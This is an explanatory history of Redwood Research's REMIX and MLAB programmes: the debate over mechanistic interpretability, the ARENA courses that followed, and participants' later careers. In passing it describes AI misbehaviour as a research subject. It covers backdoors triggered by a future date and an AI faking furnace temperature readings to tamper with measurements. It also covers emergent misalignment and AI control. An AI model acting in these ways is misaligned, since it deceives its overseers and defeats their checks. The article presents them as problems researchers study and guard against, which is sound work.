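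Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected to a similar argument about its adversarial training project. He thought people could tell a convincing story in hindsight about why any ambitious project was bound to fail. But he agreed that Redwood had taken too long to notice that its approach to adversarial training wasn't working. A one-month programme at least limits this kind of mistake, because a group can't spend half a year on a bad idea.

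The critics, who posted under the name Omega, also objected to the cost. They estimated that as much as 25 to 30 per cent of Redwood's spending had gone on expanding projects such as REMIX before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in. They didn't say how they reached this figure or how much of it was for REMIX. They conceded that expanding early was easier to defend before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major funder of effective altruism, and many people in the movement had thought it had more money than good projects to spend it on. Redwood announced REMIX about two weeks before the collapse and ran most of it afterwards.

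As an alternative, a member of the group suggested giving 20 early-career researchers about $100,000 each to work on interpretability for a year, with a call to a mentor perhaps once a month. Redwood could then give more money to those who did well or hire them. The plan would cost about $2 million and offer very little mentorship, so it is an odd remedy for the failures the critics described. Its advantage is that someone with a year can recover from a bad first project, whereas a REMIX participant who lost two weeks to one had only about a week left.

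Nate Thomas didn't mention REMIX in his reply, but much of what he wrote about Redwood's growth applies to it. He wrote that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him several times about growing without a clear idea of what research Redwood wanted to produce. He had worried that waiting would mean learning more slowly and giving fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. He also defended causal scrubbing, the method REMIX was built around, as Redwood's most significant output so far.

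Few participants published accounts of REMIX. One wrote on LessWrong, just after finishing, that the month had taught them that life can sometimes be "an order of magnitude better". This is high praise for the experience, but it isn't evidence about the research. Another person, a member of Constellation who had taken part in Redwood's programmes, told Omega that the spending culture was "a little over the top", and that unused servers had run up bills of more than $10,000 before anyone shut them down. It is unclear from the comment whether the servers were connected to REMIX.

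The critics also objected that Redwood didn't intend to continue this line of research for more than about another six months, and they questioned whether REMIX could have been justified even on optimistic assumptions. It could have been justified as training, because people who had learned to design experiments on a language model could use that skill elsewhere, and Beth Barnes counted REMIX among the Redwood programmes that had helped ARC Evals find staff. The objection is much stronger against REMIX as research, because Redwood had hoped to build on a large collection of explanations and was already losing interest in collecting them.

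## Why Redwood lost confidence in mechanistic interpretability

Redwood's doubts began before REMIX, and it gave up this line of research within a few months of publishing causal scrubbing. The fullest account is a conversation Redwood published in January 2026 between Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague who had helped write and teach MLAB's exercises. Greenblatt remembered that they were "already much more pessimistic" before REMIX started. Shlegeris said he lost more confidence around December 2022, when REMIX stopped for a week's holiday. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, wondering whether the research deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and grew more sceptical as he thought about it.

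The organisers were recalling these events about three years later, and Redwood sounded more hopeful at the time. In October 2022, Nadeau and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover, though the same post included Shlegeris's doubts. On 3 December, Redwood Research wrote that it was still excited about causal scrubbing and expected to rely on it in future interpretability work. People announcing a programme or a new method tend to stress the good news, but hindsight may also have made the early doubts seem stronger than they were. The order of events is more certain, because Shlegeris had already written in January 2024 that the negative results from causal scrubbing led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later.

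### Explanations that left too much out

Shlegeris and his colleagues were shaken when causal scrubbing gave low scores to several well-known explanations they had believed were good. Greenblatt felt that the published research had led them to expect more understanding than anyone had, though he acknowledged that they might have read it carelessly.

But a low score could just as well be a reason to keep working, since someone might still find the rest of the explanation.

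Greenblatt and Shlegeris later debated this in writing with Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the two sides disagreed even about whether induction heads exist. The Redwood side denied that any head is well explained as continuing repeated sequences, and guessed that a short program doing exactly that would recover only 10 to 20 per cent of what a so-called induction head contributes.

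Nanda replied that Anthropic's original paper had shown only that some heads sometimes do this, and hadn't claimed that they do nothing else. Researchers had since found heads that behave this way in models with up to 13 billion weights. He thought language models could have been entirely incomprehensible, and that induction heads were good evidence that they aren't.

Finding the same recognisable behaviour in many models is a real discovery, even though the standard account of it is incomplete.

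### "Is" and "was"

Greenblatt's own research, most of which Redwood never published, gave them a better reason for pessimism. He studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, not because it looked easy to explain. Shlegeris had mentioned the early results when Redwood announced REMIX.

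He used models with two to four layers and rewrote their calculations as a sum:

preference for "was" = effects of single words + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

In an invented example, "yesterday" adds 2 points in favour of "was" and "says" takes away 1. In "Yesterday's report says the bridge", the pair might take away another 1.5, because the report is a day old but the bridge is still there. The total is 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which slightly favours "is". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 single-token effects and 2.5 billion effects of ordered pairs. Greenblatt and his colleagues spent a lot of time on software to make the effects of longer combinations feasible to compute.

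Greenblatt also read huge amounts of web text to find out what the terms were doing, and found many small rules. For example, the model might attend a little more to a capitalised word, and another term would then subtract part of the effect. He could list many of these rules, but he found no simple description that reproduced the model's choices, short of training another model.

The study is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it, and Greenblatt wasn't sure that he had described the models at the right level. A sum of word effects can make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose a model prefers "was" by 1 point whenever the text contains at least one past date. With two dates, the single effects add up to 2, so the sum needs a correction of −1 for the pair. With three dates, it needs three corrections of −1 for the pairs and one of +1 for the triple, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. For a long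 text full of dates, expressing this one short rule would take a very long list of terms.

Other researchers had similar trouble with different methods, which makes it less likely that Greenblatt's method was the only cause. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no detailed explanation of how even a very simple network recognises handwritten digits once it has a hidden layer, a layer of neurons between input and output. Anthropic's team broke such networks down into parts, each of which often matched one way of drawing a digit. But to reproduce the network's internal values accurately, they needed either a number of parts comparable to the number of images or many parts active at once.

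They also discussed a study by Nanda and others of how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The attention heads that pass on the answer were fairly easy to follow, but the feed-forward layers that retrieve it were not. The researchers disproved several simple theories of how those layers look up the answer.

Olah and colleagues suggested two reasons why small networks may make interpretability look less promising than it is. Small networks may lack the clear concepts that larger ones learn. The difficulty may also come from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In one experimental model, the same neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases such as "many of". The neuron seems to make no sense on its own, but the model could distinguish the cases by combining it with other information in the residual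 stream. Greenblatt thought that larger models make the problem easier in some ways but mostly don't help.

### How much an explanation has to cover

Greenblatt took a second lesson from "is" and "was". If changing one part of a model changes its answer as researchers predicted, they have found one way the model reaches that answer. They can easily mistake it for the only or main way unless they measure how much of the effect it accounts for. He thought researchers often chose what was easiest to study, first by picking a simple behaviour and then by dividing up the model so that the easily understood parts stood out.

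Nanda's best counterexample was a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression, meaning it lowers the probability of a word the model would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. Researchers he supervised tested their explanation on ordinary text rather than on sentences chosen to suit it. The head kept 77 per cent of its effect when they restricted it to roughly this behaviour, and 30 to 40 per cent when they used a more specific account. Testing on ordinary text answers part of the complaint, although the researchers had still chosen which head to study. The Redwood side thought the percentages were far too low.

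Greenblatt's rough threshold for a large model was 99 per cent. An example with invented figures shows why he set it so high. Suppose a program that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 7, GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1 and GPT-4 has a loss of 2.0. An explanation of GPT-4 that recovers 98 per cent of the gap between 7 and 2.0 has a loss of 2.1, the same as GPT-3.5. It could miss everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 can't, and those abilities may be the ones that matter for safety. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the Redwood side also put the real figure at about 98 per cent, but said someone should double-check it.

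Nanda found this compelling but thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a limited number of places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that researchers could study those places directly. He suggested taking a task that small models can't do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and looking for a small part of a large model that preserves 80 per cent of its advantage. Shlegeris agreed that this would be a good test but expected it to fail.

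Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more optimistic about interpretability, replied in the comments that he wasn't convinced the work needed to reach 99 per cent to be useful. But he accepted much of Redwood's description of the problem, writing that with existing methods, researchers can reach 99 per cent only by including so much of the model that they hardly simplify it. He was also pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing every concept inside it.

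### When a simpler method will do

In late 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt also asked what a good explanation of a model would be useful for. They went through problems that seemed to require looking inside a model and very often found an easier approach that didn't involve explaining it. Redwood soon found the same in practice when it tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. It began with elaborate methods partly inspired by causal scrubbing, but simple ones worked better.

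One simple method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. To find out whether a model represents a statement as true, researchers can collect true and false statements, record the numbers each one produces inside the model, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. They don't need to know how the model computes the answer.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher later at Anthropic, pointed out how this could go wrong. Suppose a model has one internal signal for whether a statement is true and another for whether people believe it. If the two agree on every statement researchers can label, the probe may learn the wrong one. It would then fail when the model has information its supervisors lack, which is when they need the probe most. A partial explanation of the model could help researchers tell the signals apart. If one signal depends on parts of the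 model that handle social reasoning, it is probably the one for what people believe.

Marks cited an image classifier that people had improved in a similar way, using a rough idea of which attention heads dealt with things like colour and location to remove those most likely to mislead it when identifying birds. ryan_greenblatt and colleagues discussed the proposal at length in the comments. Greenblatt found it fairly reasonable, but suspected that the bird task was so easy that the classifier could lose many parts and still work. He feared that researchers looking for a truth signal might find 30,000 that all looked somewhat right, with no clear way to choose among them.

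The proposal also depends on finding a model's real internal signals. By 2023, many researchers hoped to find them with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to express a model's internal values as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, warned that the items might reflect patterns in the data instead of concepts the model uses. He imagined a network that draws animals from fifty numbers for traits such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might find a "giraffe" item even though the drawing part of the network has no concept of a giraffe.

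Marks and two colleagues had run an experiment that partly answers this. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, then on the same model with its weights replaced by random numbers. With random weights, the most interesting features responded to single tokens, and most of the others showed no obvious pattern. The trained model gave much better results, so the features depend on something the model has learned. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses them in its calculations.

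Greenblatt reads more recent work as supporting Redwood's preference for simple methods. In the 2026 conversation, he discussed Anthropic's auditing games, in which investigators try to find a problem deliberately put into a model. The investigators had made progress by noticing which individual concepts were active, without explaining in detail how the model used them. Greenblatt thought even weaker tools might have been enough. But the games are also evidence against dismissing interpretability completely, because a shallow look inside the model did help.

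### What the field hopes for now

Nanda's own hopes have become more modest. In July 2025, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely and now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. His shift supports Redwood's doubts about complete explanations, especially since he had argued the other side, but it also weakens the case for giving up the subject because he still expects it to help.

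Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic. He wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was "on the right track" and had a real chance of success, but he worried that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to understand it. Some of the people closest to Redwood's work also stayed in the field. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the IOI circuit, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which describes what researchers still had to solve.

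### The verdict on Redwood's own work

In the 2026 conversation, Greenblatt suggested that Redwood might reasonably have skipped interpretability, and Shlegeris agreed that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". He had already said in his January 2024 review that he wished Redwood had never bothered with it. He also thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and he advised people who study the inside of models to judge their methods by how well the methods perform practical tasks.

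Redwood's loss of confidence was partly about its own strengths. Shlegeris chose interpretability because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but that turned out not to be the most important skill. He came to believe that Redwood was better at working out what to do when time is short and an AI company is behaving recklessly. Another group could share all his doubts about interpretability and still be well suited to the work.

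Some of their other regrets fit this verdict less well, because they are reasons to have done interpretability differently. Greenblatt thought they had put too much effort into finding one method for everything and had been bad at knowing when to give up. Shlegeris wished they had behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting what they saw. For example, they could have copied a model's internal values from one prompt to another and written up the effects. We can't tell from Redwood's results how well these approaches would have worked.

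Redwood moved to other safety research in 2023. Shlegeris now thinks interpretability is worth doing for more limited purposes than the ones that first attracted him. Greenblatt has wondered whether Redwood overcorrected and became too reluctant to try ambitious projects.

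## Courses built on the MLAB curriculum

Redwood did not run a third MLAB, but other groups were running shorter versions within a few months of the second. In February 2023 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, in England, announced its next bootcamp and mentioned others "earlier this year in Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston". The longest-lasting successor, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), finished its eighth run in June 2026.

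### The two-week versions

One of the winter courses was called WMLB, probably short for Winter ML Bootcamp. Rio P, who announced a bootcamp in Oxford in 2023, planned to condense MLAB from three weeks to two "similarly to how WMLB was condensed last year". Callum McDougall, the founder of ARENA, recalled helping at a Boston Winter ML Bootcamp in early 2023, which he called "an MLAB spin-off" in *How ARENA course material gets made*. A course held around New Year would fit both dates, but Berkeley also had a winter bootcamp, and WMLB may have referred to both courses.

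The Cambridge group had 125 applicants for 20 places at its camp in January 2023. It then announced the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB) for 26 March to 8 April, with 20 to 25 places and a curriculum "based on MLAB". Participants would again build a series of models, from ResNets to transformers.

Richard Ren, an undergraduate who went to the January camp, thought he had been at least three to five times as productive there as he would have been alone. The organisers chose his comment for their advertisement, so it may not be typical. Teams from the same camp took first and second place in a mechanistic interpretability hackathon run by another organisation, Apart Research. That is more impressive, though the teams included teaching assistants.

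Rio P's Oxford course was smaller, with just under ten participants and two or three teaching assistants. An early version of the announcement, *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford*, gave the date as mid-September 2023, and Rio P later confirmed 23 September to 7 October. The timetable kept most of MLAB's first week, including the renderer, ResNet and backpropagation. Participants would build GPT on the fifth day, then spend three days on interpretability and two on reinforcement learning. The course dropped BERT and training on several processors.

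Rio P marked most of the exercises as suitable for a CPU and recommended a GPU for only a few, so a small group could repeat most of the course on its own laptops.

### What ARENA took from MLAB

McDougall first learned about the IOI circuit from a talk at the second MLAB, though he didn't mention whether he was there as a participant. He then explained it to people at the Boston camp and later turned it into exercises for ARENA.

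ARENA advertised its second run, in London from 22 May to 30 June 2023, as comparable to MLAB or WMLB but longer, with more time for open-ended projects. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) reviewed the run in *ARENA 2.0*. They had combined MLAB's curriculum with one by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton and used feedback from the first ARENA, which had also drawn on both curricula.

| MLAB, 2022 | ARENA, 2023 | ARENA, 2026 |
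|---|---|---|
| First week: PyTorch, ResNet, training methods, backpropagation | Fundamentals, 5 days | Fundamentals, 1 optional week |
| Second week: BERT, GPT-2, some interpretability | Transformers and interpretability, 8 days | Transformers and interpretability, 1 week |
| End of second week, start of third: parallel training | Training at scale, 4 days | No separate chapter |
| Third week: mostly reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, 7 days | Reinforcement learning, 1 week |
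| No equivalent | No equivalent | Evaluating language models, 1 week |
| Optional fourth week: projects | Final projects | Final projects, 1 week |

McDougall wrote that MLAB's exercises "underpin most of the first chapter", which covers fundamentals. The later chapters draw more on other people's work. Several sections on transformers are based on Neel Nanda's public tutorials, and David Quarel worked on much of the reinforcement learning material. So ARENA adapted MLAB's first week fairly directly, while the rest of the course mostly follows MLAB's order and way of teaching.

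The results of the 2023 survey, which 16 participants answered, supported that way of teaching. The transformers chapter got a median score of 9 out of 10 for structure, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. Participants who had wanted to learn about large-scale training complained that the exercises relied on existing software libraries, which hid the details they needed to understand. They would have preferred to build more from first principles, as MLAB's participants had. McDougall and O'Rourke also thought that too little testing on students had weakened the two lower-rated chapters. They decided to break up the training-at-scale chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere.

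### What ARENA added

McDougall usually bases a new set of exercises on someone else's code or paper. He reproduces the main results, often over one intense weekend, and then divides his solution into pieces that each teach one idea. Anything that confused him is likely to become a hint. He likes each section to end with a graph or some output from a language model, because students find that more satisfying than passing a test.

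For the IOI exercises, he had to write several versions of path patching, a technique that changes what one part of a model passes to another without changing its other connections. Some versions were complicated, so he began with the simplest case, in which students change only what a part contributes directly to the final residual stream.

The course seems to leave out causal scrubbing, Redwood's own test and the method at the centre of its next programme. McDougall said he had chosen not to write exercises on "causal tracing", but he may well have meant causal scrubbing, because he named Redwood's parentheses classifier as the obvious model to use. He thought the method was no longer a very active area of research, and that students wouldn't much enjoy carefully carrying out an exact algorithm.

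By 2026, ARENA also spent a week on evaluations, a topic MLAB did not cover. Evaluations test what a language model can do and how it tends to behave. Participants decide which dangers to test for, use a language model to generate questions, and build agents, programs that let a model take actions as well as answer questions. They run their tests with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

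After its seventh run, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that take a day or two each. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that look for problems in other models. ARENA also added exercises on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users.

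These additions give ARENA much more alignment content than MLAB had, but they leave less time for each topic. ARENA spent eight days on transformers and interpretability in 2023 and five in 2026, although there was more material to cover. Some participants in the latest run thought they and others had got through only about half of it.

### The 2026 cohorts

ARENA now runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that serves it much as Constellation served MLAB. ARENA surveyed everyone who finished its two courses in 2026, once before the first day and once on the last day.

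| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5 January–6 February | 25 May–26 June |
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 29 | 27, of whom 26 finished |
| Interpretability, self-rated before and after | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, self-rated | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations, self-rated | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.7 | 8.8 |

Competition for places has increased sharply. The acceptance rate was about 6 per cent for ARENA's eighth run, compared with 16 per cent at the Cambridge camp of January 2023. The 6 per cent figure assumes that ARENA made 35 offers. Its account of the run gives both 30 and 35, but 35 is probably right because 27 people started and eight couldn't come.

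ARENA has complete surveys from before and after its course, which are better data than Redwood published about MLAB, but they record participants' opinions of their own skills. ARENA did not test whether participants could build a network before or after the course. The self-ratings are fairly specific; in the eighth run, for example, participants' confidence in building a deep Q-network rose from 3.3 to 7.9. ARENA also asked them afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high.

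ARENA also asked participants how long they would have taken to learn the material alone. The average answers for the eighth run were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. These add up to 9.6 weeks for material that ARENA covers in four, so participants thought they had learned about 2.4 times as fast on the course. This estimate is more modest than Ren's and comes from a whole cohort. One participant doubted that speed was the main benefit, and said the course mattered because it provided the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

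The low figure for evaluations is consistent with participants' complaints that the week's exercises were less polished and that they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Only one of the 26 chose that week as their favourite part. Some of these problems may be inherent in the subject, since there is no correct evaluation to compare a new one with.

Building GPT-2 from scratch is still popular. One participant in the eighth run said they felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours" on the day they built it.

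Overall enjoyment fell by almost a point between the two runs, but the teaching score fell only from 8.9 to 8.7. London had several heatwaves during the eighth run, participants' rooms had no air conditioning, and the journey to the office took 40 minutes. About ten participants also criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed.

Six people left ARENA's eighth run with full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, two of them because they had attended ARENA. In the seventh run, four people were doing so, one of them as a direct result of the course.

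### How the exercises spread

Although people had to request the material from Redwood through a form, it soon spread beyond a small circle. People who had taken one course went on to teach later ones. Rudolf Laine learned the material at the original MLAB and was a teaching assistant at the January camp in Cambridge. CaMLAB's organisers particularly wanted teaching assistants who had completed MLAB, WMLB or the Cambridge winter camp.

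Others copied MLAB's format without having attended it. The organiser of the Finnish bootcamp of August 2022 recalled in *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection* wanting to "replicate the whole environment" of MLAB, but the bootcamp did not necessarily use MLAB's exercises.

The exercises reached far more people through public repositories. A copy of MLAB's exercises appeared on GitHub, where ARENA also published its own. By September 2023, more than 2,800 people had visited the site hosting ARENA's exercises, and over 300 had joined an online group for people studying them. Neel Nanda also used them to train 15 researchers he was mentoring, six of whom ranked them among their three most helpful resources. On a personal page called *ARENA*, a programmer describes working through the course with a study group unconnected to the London programme.

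Other bootcamps could then build on ARENA instead of asking Redwood. OAISI, an AI safety group in Oxford, offered the two-week *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (ARBOx) from 30 June to 11 July 2025, which included ARENA content. Participants were to build GPT-2 small, learn some reinforcement learning and replicate a paper or two, perhaps the one on the IOI circuit. ARBOx therefore included MLAB's central exercise and some of Redwood's research, both through ARENA.

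Machine Learning for Good (ML4Good), which runs bootcamps in France and elsewhere, has a looser connection to MLAB. It asked to use parts of ARENA's material in 2023. Its students probably did some exercises descended from MLAB's if those parts came from the chapter on fundamentals, but may have done none if they came from a later chapter. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a technical ML4Good bootcamp for autumn 2026, with locations near Lyon and in the English Midlands.

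Like Redwood, ARENA selects participants who are likely to work on safety, but it can't choose who uses its public website. Good public teaching material might also help people make AI more powerful, a risk that Redwood's approach partly avoided. In 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke gave this as one reason for holding back exercises on some new subjects. The extra risk from publishing the fundamentals is probably small, since many free courses already explain how to build a ResNet.

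### Length, entry requirements and cost

| Course | Dates | Length | Places | Use of MLAB's material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMLB | Winter 2022–23 | Shorter than MLAB | Unknown | Condensed it |
| CaMLAB | March–April 2023 | 2 weeks | 20–25 planned | Adapted it |
| ARENA 2.0 | May–June 2023 | 6 weeks | 15–25 planned | Adapted it and added other material |
| Oxford MLAB | September–October 2023 | 2 weeks | Just under 10 planned | Condensed it |
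| ARBOx | June–July 2025 | 2 weeks | Unknown | Used ARENA's version |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 4–5 weeks | 27 started | Kept it mainly for the fundamentals |

The two-week courses were easier to enter than MLAB. CaMLAB asked for Python and basic linear algebra, plus 12 to 24 hours of preparation, and its participants ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced software engineers. ARBOx also asked for some knowledge of AI safety, such as from an introductory course, but looked for people new to interpretability.

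By contrast, ARENA now says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Of the 26 people who finished the eighth run, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Only two were full-time undergraduate or master's students, whereas students made up about two-thirds of the first MLAB.

None of the organisers appears to have published a cost per participant. They all promised to pay at least part of participants' expenses. CaMLAB provided accommodation and paid for travel up to a limit. The Oxford version of MLAB covered housing and travel within the UK. ARBOx offered accommodation to people from outside Oxford, along with lunch and possibly some help with travel.

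For its 2023 run, ARENA planned to pay each participant between $3,000 and $4,500, which had to cover their accommodation. With 15 to 25 participants, the total would be $45,000 to $112,500 before travel, meals, office space and staff. McDougall and O'Rourke admitted that the course had been "quite expensive" and thought they could keep most of its value on a much smaller budget. ARENA cut the next run, in January 2024, from six weeks to four and moved it to the London Initiative for Safe AI, where desks were cheaper. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2026) records a grant of $98,186 to ARENA in November 2023, but the grant may have paid for only part of the January run or for other work as well.

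## Where participants and teaching assistants went

Redwood has published job figures only for the first MLAB, held in January 2022. Buck and Nadeau reported that by May 2022 Redwood had hired three participants and three teaching assistants. A fourth participant turned down an offer for a job elsewhere in effective altruism, outside alignment.

Redwood hired three of the 28 participants, or about 11 per cent. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work straight away, which leaves nine or ten who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, Redwood made offers to more than 40 per cent of them and hired about a third. But an offer could have gone to a student who left university early or agreed to start later.

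These are high rates for a three-week course, but they don't show that the course got anyone a job. Redwood had tested applicants before admitting them and was advertising vacancies that November, so some of the three might have applied and been hired anyway. Redwood also laid off staff in several rounds over the following year, so some of the six may not have stayed long.

Redwood didn't say how many teaching assistants it had in January, so there is no equivalent rate for them. There were presumably far fewer than 28, so teaching at MLAB would have led to a job at Redwood more often than studying there did. That would be unsurprising, since the teaching assistants already knew the material and Redwood could watch them explain it and fix other people's code for three weeks.

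### Ryan Greenblatt's route

Greenblatt is the clearest example of someone who came to Redwood to teach and then stayed as a researcher. He has a degree in applied mathematics and computer science from Brown University, and his background includes trading and robotics. According to his Redwood profile, he has worked there since December 2021, the month before the first bootcamp.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that Greenblatt had agreed to write exercises for MLAB and then work as a teaching assistant. Once he arrived, the two started working on other things together and enjoyed it, so Redwood moved him to research.

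Greenblatt's first project there was theoretical work on relaxed adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training needs a real input on which the model fails, but some of these inputs are impossible to produce. For example, a model might plan to misbehave only after a date ten years from now, and nobody can show it authentic news from that date. Relaxed adversarial training would use a description of such an input instead. Greenblatt worked on the idea for a while without experimenting on an actual model. He still thinks this was fairly reasonable, but it didn't lead anywhere.

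After his interpretability research on "is" and "was", Greenblatt worked on detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the evidence people use to judge its work. A system in charge of a furnace might fake the temperature readings instead of cooling the furnace. He expected the project to be easy, but finding test cases he liked took a long time, and the models available to Redwood were too weak for some of what he wanted to try. The simplest detection methods worked best.

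At the end of a meeting, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked Greenblatt and Shlegeris what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems right now. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, and then about two months. He noticed that almost every promising method they could clearly describe worked by preventing the AI from doing something, catching it if it did, or setting up checks and balances. They came to call this AI control, and it became Greenblatt's next subject and a new research direction for Redwood.

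MLAB contributed to Greenblatt's career by bringing him to Redwood. The training itself contributed little, since he already knew enough machine learning to write the exercises. He may be one of the three teaching assistants in Redwood's count, in which case the count includes someone who had started at Redwood before the course began.

### AI companies

Dane Sherburn's career looks more like what MLAB's organisers intended for participants. He took a master's degree in mathematics and computer science at Imperial College London, attended MLAB, and in autumn 2022 joined MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. His mentor was William Saunders, then a research engineer at OpenAI. Sherburn's poster on getting models to criticise step-by-step reasoning in arithmetic problems tied for first place at a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI. MATS's *Dane Sherburn*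 lists OpenAI as his current employer.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to MLAB. MATS gave Sherburn a mentor from the company he later joined, and his degree would have been useful to any employer. If Redwood and MATS each counted the people they had helped into AI jobs, both could reasonably include him, so adding the two totals would count him twice.

Shlegeris also remembered a very young participant from a well-known trading firm who'd had little contact with the AI safety community. The trader told the organisers frankly that he was unlikely to work on safety afterwards because he would have to give up a very high salary. When Shlegeris ran into him years later, the trader was doing safety work at an AI company.

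The trader is the best example of a participant whose plans changed, since he had said beforehand what he expected to do. But other things had changed too, including pay. Shlegeris joked that the trader had made a mistake by not moving into safety work sooner, because some safety jobs at AI companies would have paid more than his hedge fund. If he switched careers because the pay had improved, a job offer may have mattered more than the bootcamp.

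### Work that makes AI more powerful

Some graduates may have gone on to capabilities work, which means making AI systems more powerful, but nobody has published a count. MATS doesn't describe Sherburn's role at OpenAI, which employs people to do both safety and capabilities work, so his employer alone doesn't show whether his role involves capabilities.

MLAB prepared people for such jobs. Shlegeris said its curriculum was "not that different" from the best one for machine-learning work outside Redwood. Redwood preferred people who already cared about alignment, which probably reduced the number who took such jobs. But people's motives can change once they have a well-paid job and colleagues with other priorities.

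A few such graduates needn't cancel out the benefit of the rest. If Redwood's 2021 guess of about 100 alignment researchers worldwide was right, one more researcher enlarged that field by about 1 per cent, far more than one more engineer enlarged an industry of many thousands. This argument assumes that the extra researcher does useful work and that the extra engineer is fairly ordinary. One exceptional engineer at a leading company could easily reverse this conclusion.

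The two kinds of work also overlap. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both less harmful and more attractive as a product. And a safety researcher at an AI company still works for an organisation that builds more powerful models. Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought staff at Anthropic had historically been under pressure to be optimistic about how the company would handle the risks. Greenblatt nevertheless accepted that a comparatively careful company could do more good by continuing than by stopping, if its competitors would carry on anyway. People's views on that question will affect whether they count an MLAB graduate on such a company's safety team as a success.

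### Nonprofits, teaching and policy

Beth Barnes, one of the best-known people to have taken MLAB, praised it highly. She ran ARC Evals, which later became the independent nonprofit METR. Shlegeris was glad that she knew more machine learning, but said that for much of METR's existence he wouldn't have described her work as direct AI safety research, though many other people would. A count of graduates "working on AI safety" therefore depends on how the person counting defines that work.

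Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was a teaching assistant at MLAB in Berkeley and later at ARENA in London. In 2022 he founded ML4Good, the French bootcamp, and began teaching a course on the safety of general-purpose AI at ENS Paris-Saclay, a university near Paris. Since 2024 he has run the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a seven-person Paris nonprofit he co-founded. He has also worked on policy.

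*CV Segerie 2026* also lists Segerie as an official evaluator for the European Union's AI Office from 2026 to 2028. He belongs to a consortium that assesses the risk of AI systems manipulating people. He started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. Its more than 200 signatories include 12 Nobel laureates.

MLAB's role in Segerie's career is uncertain. He doesn't say which of the two runs he taught at. If he taught at the August run, his own bootcamp, ML4Good, came first, since it was already inviting applications in June 2022. He mentions MLAB on his website but not in his CV.

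Some of Redwood's staff moved on to related work. Max Nadeau, who helped organise the second MLAB and REMIX, later worked on a call for proposals through which Open Philanthropy planned to give roughly $40 million to technical safety research. According to his profile on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Chris MacLeod, an engineer who developed the curriculum for both programmes, also worked on METR's evaluations, tutored people who wanted to enter the field and helped FAR.AI with technical recruiting.

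| Person | Role in the programmes | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | MLAB participant | Nonprofit: METR |
| Dane Sherburn | MLAB participant | AI company: OpenAI |
| Unnamed trader | MLAB participant | AI company: safety work |
| Rudolf Laine | MLAB participant | Teaching: Cambridge winter camp |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Wrote exercises, came as a teaching assistant | Redwood |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | MLAB teaching assistant | Teaching and policy: ML4Good, CeSIA |
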